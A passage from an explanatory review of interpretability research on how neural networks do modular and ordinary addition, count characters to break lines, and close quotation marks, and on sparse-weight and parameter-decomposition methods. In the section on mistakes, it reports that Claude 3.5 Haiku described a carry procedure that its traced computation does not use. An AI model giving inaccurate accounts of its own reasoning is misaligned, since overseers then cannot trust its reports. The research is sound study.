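where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, seven frequencies are enough. Making the modulus ten times larger adds only three more. The networks followed this slow growth over a wide range of moduli, both prime and composite.

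McCracken and colleagues tested the template on ordinary MLP networks and on clock and pizza transformers, with one to four layers. In the MLP networks, they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of waves and keep perfect accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed products of waves. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

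This is good evidence that the variants share a strategy. But the template is general because it leaves out how a network combines *a* with *b*, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Someone who knew only the template would have no reason to expect pizza networks to fail on opposite pairs. The group result is also less complete than the one for modular addition, because McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander's work for shuffles and didn't examine the many groups in between.

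### Why training favours waves

A network could solve modular addition with weights that have no simple wave pattern. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for one kind of network, such solutions have a smaller margin than the best possible with the same total weight. The *margin* on a question is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any question. A small enough penalty on the size of the weights favours the network with the largest margin for its total weight.

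In their network, a neuron adds a weight u for the first number to a weight v for the second, squares the total, and passes it on through output weights w. Its average contribution to the margin is proportional to

û(1) v̂(1) ŵ(−1) + û(2) v̂(2) ŵ(−2) + …

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in the first set of weights, and v̂ and ŵ are the strengths in the others. (ŵ has a minus sign because of how the Fourier transform lines up the output.) Each term multiplies three strengths, while the penalty depends on their squares. Suppose the neuron's squared strengths can total 3. Putting everything on one frequency allows each of the three strengths to be 1, for a product of 1. Splitting the total evenly between two frequencies makes each strength 0.71 and each product 0.35, which adds up to only 0.71. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency.

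The network as a whole has a larger margin when it uses many frequencies. If a network modulo 7 has a fixed total output strength and puts all of it on frequency 1, its margin is 0.38, as in the table. Dividing the same strength equally among the three frequencies gives 3.50/3, or 1.17. According to the theorem, every neuron in a network with the largest possible margin has one frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. Morwani and colleagues also proved a corresponding result for representations of certain groups, including the shuffles of up to five objects.

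The theorem applies to one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on all possible pairs with an unusual penalty on the weights. In experiments, ordinary ReLU networks came close, with neurons that had about 90% of their strength at one frequency. However, the mod-113 transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable table of starting vectors or a second hidden layer is enough to reduce the number of frequencies a network uses, but they don't know why.

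*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses how a two-layer network reaches its solution during training, which a theorem about the best solution doesn't describe. It predicts that Fourier features emerge one at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and they develop periodic features even though ordinary sums don't wrap around. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a model's MLP layers used low-frequency waves to estimate the size of a sum, while its attention layers used high-frequency waves to do modular arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this Fourier structure is common to language models but doesn't guarantee a geometry from which later layers can easily extract a number's remainder. In models trained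 on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer split numbers determined whether Fourier structure developed.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models and proposed that each represents a number on a *helix*. A helix is a circle stretched out along an axis, like the thread of a screw, so it can represent both a number's size and its position in a cycle. The proposed helix has several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, the model manipulates the helices for *a* and *b* to obtain the one for *a* + *b*, as in the clock algorithm. Interventions on the helix strongly affected addition and subtraction, and the helix also contributed to multiplication and division.

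In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the language models they tested do arithmetic mostly with many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. They found a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron might be active when the second number is between 50 and 60, and another when the answer ends in 5. An unordered combination of these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

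The third account comes from an attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum as near 92. A parallel path used features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to find the last digit, 5. The outputs of both paths then combined to activate features for 95. The same last-digit features were also active outside arithmetic exercises, for example when the model predicted a journal's publication year from its volume number.

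| Account | What happens on 36 + 59 | Evidence of coverage | Errors it leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | The two numbers combine on every circle: 5 on the circle of 10, 95 on the circle of 100 | Causal tests in three models | Answers next to 95, or answers in the same place on the circles, such as 195 |
| Heuristic neurons | Neurons for "90 to 99", "ends in 5" and other patterns each raise the scores of some answers | Most of the accuracy of several models | Irregular failures, on sums that match too few neurons |
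| Two paths | "Near 92" and "ends in 5" together select 95 | One traced sum, with its features checked on all two-digit pairs | The right last digit with the wrong tens digit, such as 85 |

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. One researcher would describe a neuron that is active for every answer ending in 5 as a rule of thumb, another as a wave with period 10, and a third as part of the last-digit path. Nikankin and colleagues differ from the others mainly in seeing no overall organisation among the neurons. Determining whether there is any requires studying what the neurons do together.

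### A calculator for months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such an organisation in Llama-3.1-8B while studying questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around the circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* presents the same work for a wider audience.

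The researchers located the addition by searching for a small set of directions that they could copy from one prompt to another with predictable results. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months separately. Right after it, swapping the month largely stopped working, and swapping the answer worked almost every time. The circle of months didn't appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in the addition.

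They also patched between tasks, copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14. At this point in the computation, the model's representations of 3 and 15 still differed, although both lead to March.

Most of layer 18's contribution to addition came from only 28 of its MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second test involved two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably leaves out some neurons with long periods.

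The neurons fell into separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On its own, a neuron in the cluster for 5 looks like a rule of thumb. One has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and a second factor that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. But each neuron also writes a vector on the circle for its period, and the cluster's vectors add up to one that points to the correct remainder. For 4 + 18, the summed vectors on the circles for 5 and 10 both point to 2. In this model, at least, neurons that look like separate heuristics work together in clusters to perform addition on circles.

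The gates may also explain where the model gets the products that the clock algorithm needs, a question left over from the small networks. Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two sums. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one factor for each of the two numbers being added, but on plain addition every neuron mixed the two numbers in both factors.

Feucht and colleagues also found the circles using addition prompts alone, then used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The study covers one model and does not explain how Llama converts 14 into February.

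### What the mistakes reveal

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no such procedure in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but developed its way of doing arithmetic separately during training. Similarly, Llama can work out dates, but Feucht and colleagues found it surprisingly unable to do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

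Errors offer a way to check such a self-description. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a model would also give 85 if its last-digit path worked and its rough estimate was somewhat low, so a single wrong answer can't distinguish the two causes. Over many sums, forgotten carries would only make answers too small, while a poor estimate would produce errors in both directions.

Llama makes some of the errors that the circles predict. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just two neurons, which track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right one. The circle for 100 puts neighbouring numbers very close together, so the model needs the small circles to separate them. Patching a sum of 14 into an addition prompt also raised the probability of 114, sometimes above that of 14. The two numbers occupy the same position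 on every circle from 2 to 100.

Many of Llama's calendar mistakes come from converting the sum to a month rather than from the addition. Among the month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had computed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

Most of this evidence concerns numbers small enough to fit on a few circles. For sums with more digits or more numbers, *The Shape of Addition* proposes that models do track something like a carry, but as a continuous quantity that they later round. If the lower digits come to 98 out of 100, the carry might be 0.98, and a little noise could push it past 1 and raise the next digit by one. This would explain why errors in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, as *Close enough?* reports. Haiku's description of carrying might therefore be more accurate for long sums than it was for 36 + 59, but nobody has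 traced a long sum in Haiku.

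## Counting characters to the end of a line: many features that are pieces of one curve

To break lines in the right place in fixed-width text, such as an old email or a scanned court ruling, a language model needs the number of characters on the current line, the document's usual line length, and the length of the next word. Unlike the numbers in an addition prompt, these don't appear in the input, which consists only of tokens without character counts.

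Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In their main example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left, so Haiku breaks the line.

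### Building the count

Attention heads in the first layer roughly count the characters in a line. Near the start of a line, each of these heads attends to the preceding line break. After a certain number of tokens, its attention shifts to the most recent tokens. The amount of attention remaining on the line break therefore indicates how many tokens the line has so far, and a token averages about four characters.

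One head attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over as many as eight. While it attends only to the break, it writes a count of around 16 characters, which is four tokens of about four characters each. Once it no longer attends to the break at all, the line must have at least 4 + 8 = 12 tokens, so it writes a count of around 48 characters. It adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

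A single head of this kind estimates the count poorly, but the heads shift their attention at different points, and their sum is much more accurate. Five first-layer heads together account for 93% of the variation in the count. Second-layer heads refine that estimate, and 11 heads across the two layers account for 97%. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* leaves the MLP layers out of this analysis because attention affected the count four times as much.

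### Ten features on one curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles.

The researchers had first found the count as separate features in a dictionary of 10 million, ten of which track position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and features for later positions have wider ranges. They resemble the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose tuning curves divide up orientation in the same way. At most positions, two or three of the count features are active, and their relative strengths show where the position falls between them. Together, the ten features reconstruct the whole curve closely, with slight kinks at the features'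 own directions.

The curve is a compromise between storing the count along a single direction and giving every count its own perpendicular direction. Fitting 150 distinguishable steps along one line would require some very long vectors, and the transformer's rescaling steps would remove much of the difference in length. Separate perpendicular directions would use up 150 dimensions. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some quantity, would have missed the curve. It recovers the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, which could suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

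The compromise has a side effect, which Gurnee and colleagues call *ringing*. The vector for a count of 60 resembles the vectors for nearby counts, points away from those somewhat further off, and partly resembles those further off still. Ringing is a form of the interference found in toy models of superposition. The researchers reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its closest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest.

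### Rotating one curve against another

Each line-break token carries the width of the line it ends, in characters, and these widths lie on a second curve. Haiku has to compare the two curves to estimate how much room is left on the current line. An attention head can do this because its score is a dot product between a query, computed here from the current count, and a key, computed from the line width.

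If both quantities lay along a single line, the dot product would simply multiply them. A count of 42 would then match a width of 80 better than a width of 50. On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between the two positions, and a head's weights can rotate one of them first. In an invented example where each character moves the position 6 degrees around a circle,

score = cos(6° × (width − count − offset))

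where the offset is the number of characters by which the head rotates the count. The table compares a head with no offset and heads with offsets of 5 and 15.

| Count | Width | Characters left | No offset | Offset 5 | Offset 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
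| 20 | 50 | 30 | −1.00 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 80 | 65 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The head with an offset of 5 has its highest score just before the line is full, whatever the width. It gives the same score with no characters left as with ten, but the head with an offset of 15 separates these two cases. One circle isn't enough because it repeats, here every 60 characters, so 65 characters left gives the same scores as 5, as the last row shows. A slower circle would avoid the repetition but put neighbouring counts closer together. Extra dimensions solve both problems.

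Haiku's *boundary heads* perform a rotation of this kind. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* compares the directions for counts and widths by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, their similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity reaches about 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern.

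The first boundary head the researchers found had a nearly one-dimensional output, so they predicted, correctly, that there would be others. The heads come in sets of about three, and each head in a set has a different offset. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the sum of all three outputs distinguishes character counts across the whole range.

### Fitting the next word

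The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so each combination of them has its own position on a plane. A straight boundary can then separate the cases where the word is longer than the space, and a break is needed, from those where it fits. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and applied it to real text. Given one place that needs a break and one that doesn't, it ranks the first higher 91% of the time.

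In the attribution graph for the aluminum example, the most influential feature is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" as the next word and a feature that is active near the end of the line. Other features are active when the next word just fits, and make a line break less likely.

Haiku doesn't seem to use the more thorough method of taking the probability of every word that won't fit and transferring it to the line break. The study leaves some steps unexplained, including how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles a next word that takes more than one token.

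### Changing the count and misleading the counter

To test the curve's role, the researchers removed the directions that carry the character count in one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for a different count. Changing only six dimensions this way was enough to control whether Haiku broke the line. Changing Haiku's estimate of the characters left in the line had a similar effect.

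The researchers then used the mechanism to design misleading inputs. In listings of changes to computer code, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions where it can make sense to start counting instead of at the line break. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the earlier line break, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the next line break.

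When Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters, a line break remained the most likely prediction in most cases, so the effect of "@@" isn't one that any odd pair would produce. The few pairs that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly from code, such as ">>" and "}}", and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The trick also worked when they asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. These results are strong evidence for the account, since it's hard to see how anyone would have thought of "@@" from Haiku's ordinary line breaks alone.

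### The same comparison in other models

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Three directions in layer 5 captured 96.8% of the variation among the average activations for each count. Removing those directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions made almost no difference.

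Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its helix closer to an ideal one, without telling it where the breaks belonged. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the breaks themselves. But when they copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training made. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the messy helix caused the errors. Similarly, on questions about months, training on the circles that Llama uses for addition raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%.

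T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping test on several open models and reported that model size doesn't explain which ones are good at it.

The comparison also occurs in tasks unrelated to line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches it. Each head is most active over a different part of the sentence, as with Haiku's boundary heads.

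These heads also work when the prompt doesn't state the length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will end at the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues copied the activations at the closing marks of shorter strings into a prompt with longer ones, and the model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. Target lengths and current positions lie on two curves, which the heads align where the position equals the target. A search through ordinary text found that the same heads also help format tables and predict where tweets quoted in news articles end. The mechanism is therefore general across tasks in one model, and a model from another developer has a similar one.

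### Where the shapes come from

Models also represent many other quantities as curves or circles. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such shapes from how often words occur near each other.

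Their starting point is a symmetry. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

A 12 × 12 table of C for the months has a simple structure, because each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main components of any such table are waves. Simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these statistics, therefore place month *m* at

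(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 30° × m

The first two coordinates form a circle, and the later ones add ripples. The strengths a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly the association between months fades with distance. If the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over six months, the second wave is roughly half as strong as the first, and the third wave is a little over a third as strong as the first. Years don't wrap around, so their predicted curve is open, with ripples. Both predictions closely match the embeddings learned from Wikipedia and activations in large language models.

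When Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics on how often months occur together, embeddings of moderate size still put the months in the right order around a circle. They attribute this to the rest of the vocabulary, which carries the same information because words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from cycles to other symmetries. For major and minor chords, it derives the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, from symmetries in how chords occur together.

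Character counts fit less directly, because a count of 42 isn't a word and has no neighbours in the text. But Gurnee and colleagues derive waves in a similar way. They start with a table of the ideal similarities between the vectors for each pair of counts, and keep only its largest components. Waves capture at most 10% less of the variation in Haiku's actual curve than the best possible directions do.

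Shai and colleagues (2024) derive a shape from the process that generated the data. They trained transformers on sequences from small artificial sources with hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep track of how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is its *belief state*, and it updates after each token x by

new belief(s′) ∝ Σₛ belief(s) × P(x and s′, given s)

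Suppose a source has two hidden states and never switches between them. In state 1 it produces "a" 80% of the time and "b" otherwise, and in state 2 the proportions are reversed. An observer's belief that it is in state 1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after "a" and to 0.94 after "aa", but returns to 0.5 after "ab" or "ba". With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for some sources the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated this pattern from the source and recovered it from the transformer's residual stream with a linear map. The prediction is unusually demanding because it specifies a whole shape in advance, but making it requires knowing the process that generates the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

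These theories explain why training produces a certain shape. They don't identify the heads and weights that place a particular input on that shape, or show that later layers use it. For example, Llama represents the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that the circle appears too late for the model to use it in adding months.

### One direction at a time, or the whole curve

A dictionary of single-direction features describes the line-break mechanism accurately but in fragments. To describe how count is compared with width, a researcher would have to list the connection between every count feature and every width feature, which takes 100 numbers if there are ten of each. The geometric description needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity a *complexity tax*.

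Goodfire makes a broader case for geometry in a series of posts and papers that began in May 2026. For example, *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder splits this curve into 23 features with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and boundaries between XML tags. The labels don't show that the features belong together or that they concern rhyme.

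Steering can also go wrong when it doesn't follow the curve. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The model represents the car's position along a curve in its activations. Moving an activation along this curve moved the car smoothly over the hills, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images. Sometimes the car jumped to a different place where the line crossed the curve.

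The best argument for keeping single-direction features comes from the line-break study. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using probes and patching without features, and made little progress. They learned from the features that they had to separate the current count from the line width, and that Haiku stores the width only at line breaks. Researchers can find features automatically, but they could fit the count curve only once they knew that the quantity was a character count. Most concepts have no such obvious scale, and Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone for the parts of the mechanism that concern the meaning of words.

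Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so the features aren't an arbitrary way of cutting up the curve. There was some further splitting, though, with three features that all covered about 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width.

Defenders of the geometric view accept much of this. Goodfire calls sparse autoencoders valuable and describes steering with single directions as "surprisingly powerful". But it objects to stopping there, because a person or program that labels features one at a time can miss what they do together. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of counting features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text. T-Tech also reports that automatic labels often miss a feature's role in counting.

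Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. A small group of features can together span the whole curve, or separate features can each cover a short stretch of it, as Haiku's count features do. In the second case, researchers have to work out which features belong to the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the count by averaging each feature's activation at every position in the line, which they could do only because they already suspected that position was the relevant variable. Goodfire found the rhyme curve with an automatic method, but left the details for a later publication.

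## Closing a quotation mark: finding mechanisms by making or splitting the weights

Directions and curves both describe a network's activations, which change with every input. The weights stay the same, so an explanation that starts from them could cover every input. Olah and colleagues explained curve detectors this way. Superposition makes the weights of language models much harder to read, as Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training new networks with readable weights and by splitting the weights of ordinary networks into readable parts.

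### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. For example, if two weights were allowed, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They reduced the number of weights allowed over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also applied a milder rule to the activations, keeping about a quarter of them.

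Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few *channels*, the individual numbers in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to keep it in one or two.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every unit an on-off switch and, with the weights fixed, trained the switches to minimise

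task loss + λ × number of units left on

A unit is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. A unit that is off stays at its average activation over the training text. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

### Nine connections

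A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two features. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "quote type" feature is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
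2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the sign of the result determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The table works through this with invented numbers, for a query of 1 and a text of four tokens.

| | Double opening mark | Single opening mark | Any other token |
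|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector (key) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Quote type (value) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 95% | 95% | under 2% |
| Contribution to the head's output | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query by holding the query constant across all the training text. This raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections aren't used for this task. Only some of the units keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

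Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. Deleting only a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, each in about a day, and they chose ones that looked simple, so the quotation-mark circuit is close to a best case.

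### Counting brackets by averaging

Another of the three circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A value channel in an attention head is active at every opening bracket. The head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so its output is the average of that channel, which measures nesting depth. A later head turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. It attends to the text only if the depth is high enough to outweigh an *attention sink*, a fixed amount in the denominator of the attention formula that absorbs attention when nothing else matches well.

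An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. In the made-up examples below, the model predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two, wrong |
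| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrong |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full, unpruned sparse model, and the long-list mistake also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. These results support the mechanism better than the circuit's small size does, because the researchers predicted the failures from the mechanism and then found them. The shared mistake doesn't prove that the ordinary models use the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the text would have the same weakness.

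The bracket description is also less complete than the one for quotation marks. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers rescaled two activations to make up for parts they considered redundant. They warn that this can hide superposition. They checked one case by replacing the supposedly redundant activation with a scaled copy of an earlier one. This did about a sixth as much damage as setting the activation to zero.

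The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the name to the token that gives the variable its value. When the name comes up again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type from there.

### The price, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Reducing the number of nonzero weights also makes a model less capable. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights improves both its ability and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary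 models.

Even in a sparse model, a single weight can belong to several circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of single weights that would hold outside any one task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have such an explanation, far more than in ordinary models, including the pretrained Pythia-70m.

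To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing ordinary model. A bridge before each attention or MLP layer translates activations between the two models in both directions. During training, they also ran hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other at a bridge, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the ordinary model's.

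The researchers then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These experiments show that the ordinary model has a direction for quote type that affects its output. Like other steering experiments, they don't show how the model produces the feature.

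### Splitting a network into parts that add up to it

*Parameter decomposition* starts with a trained network and leaves it unchanged. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey of Goodfire compares it to recovering the experts of a giant mixture-of-experts model after someone has merged them all into one network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three conditions for the components: they add up to the original weights, as few as possible account for the output on any input, and each is as simple as possible.

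The method's first version, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), turned these conditions into formulas. With θ for all the network's weights, P₁ to P_C for the components, and f for the network's output,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

minimality loss = D(f(x; θ), f(x; the top k components for x))

simplicity loss = total rank of the matrices in those k components

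D measures the difference between two outputs. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to, so a low-rank component is simple. To choose the top k components, the method estimates each one's effect on the output with gradient-based attribution, which can be inaccurate for large effects.

The later versions replaced this estimate with direct tests. The most recent, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, splits each weight matrix into

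W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a *subcomponent*. It takes the dot product of its input with V and outputs U scaled by the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

A second network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* g at each token, from 0 (removing it makes no difference) to 1 (the output depends on it). To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a *mask* m, which can take any value from g to 1. An important subcomponent thus stays in place, while an unimportant one can be present, absent or partly present. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

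| Term | Quantity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | D(original output, masked output), for the masks that do the most damage | No combination of unimportant parts should matter |
| Random reconstruction | The same, for random masks | Typical combinations should not matter |
| Importance | Average over tokens of Σ gᵖ | Few parts per token |
| Frequency | Average over tokens of Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n) | Narrow roles for each part |
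| Remainder | Squared size of Δ | Little left unexplained |

The sums run over subcomponents, p is a positive constant, and n is a subcomponent's total gᵖ over all the tokens in the batch.

### A case with known answers

The pentagon from the toy models of superposition is a useful worked example because its mechanisms are known. Its matrix W splits naturally into five subcomponents, one for each column, and each subcomponent reads one feature and writes that feature's direction.

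When only feature 1 is present, the network outputs (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Removing subcomponents 2 to 5, in any combination and to any degree, leaves this output unchanged, because the constant of −0.31 cancels the most they can add. Removing subcomponent 1 reduces the output to zero. This input therefore needs only subcomponent 1. If W were split into its two rows instead, one for each stored number, four of the five features would need both parts.

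Testing combinations matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would find neither important. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worse case, in which each training example gets an invented component that produces the right output for that example alone, and one more component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would be exact and need only one component per example, but it would reveal nothing about how the network works. The masks rule it out because switching on other examples' components would ruin the output.

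Another theoretical case shows why the frequency term is needed. A network can pack 64 known circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons, so the eight rank-one matrices in a group sum to another rank-one matrix. If each circuit is active on 15 tokens, the importance term for the group is 120, before averaging, whether the eight are separate or merged. The frequency term is 120 × log₂ 16 = 480 if they are separate and 120 × log₂ 121 ≈ 830 if they are merged, so it favours keeping the circuits separate, which is correct.

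Parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms that operate on features in superposition. It has also found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. The early results depended heavily on the choice of settings. Goodfire described the methods before the stochastic version as too brittle and compute-intensive to use beyond toy models, and reported that the stochastic version recovered known mechanisms far more stably.

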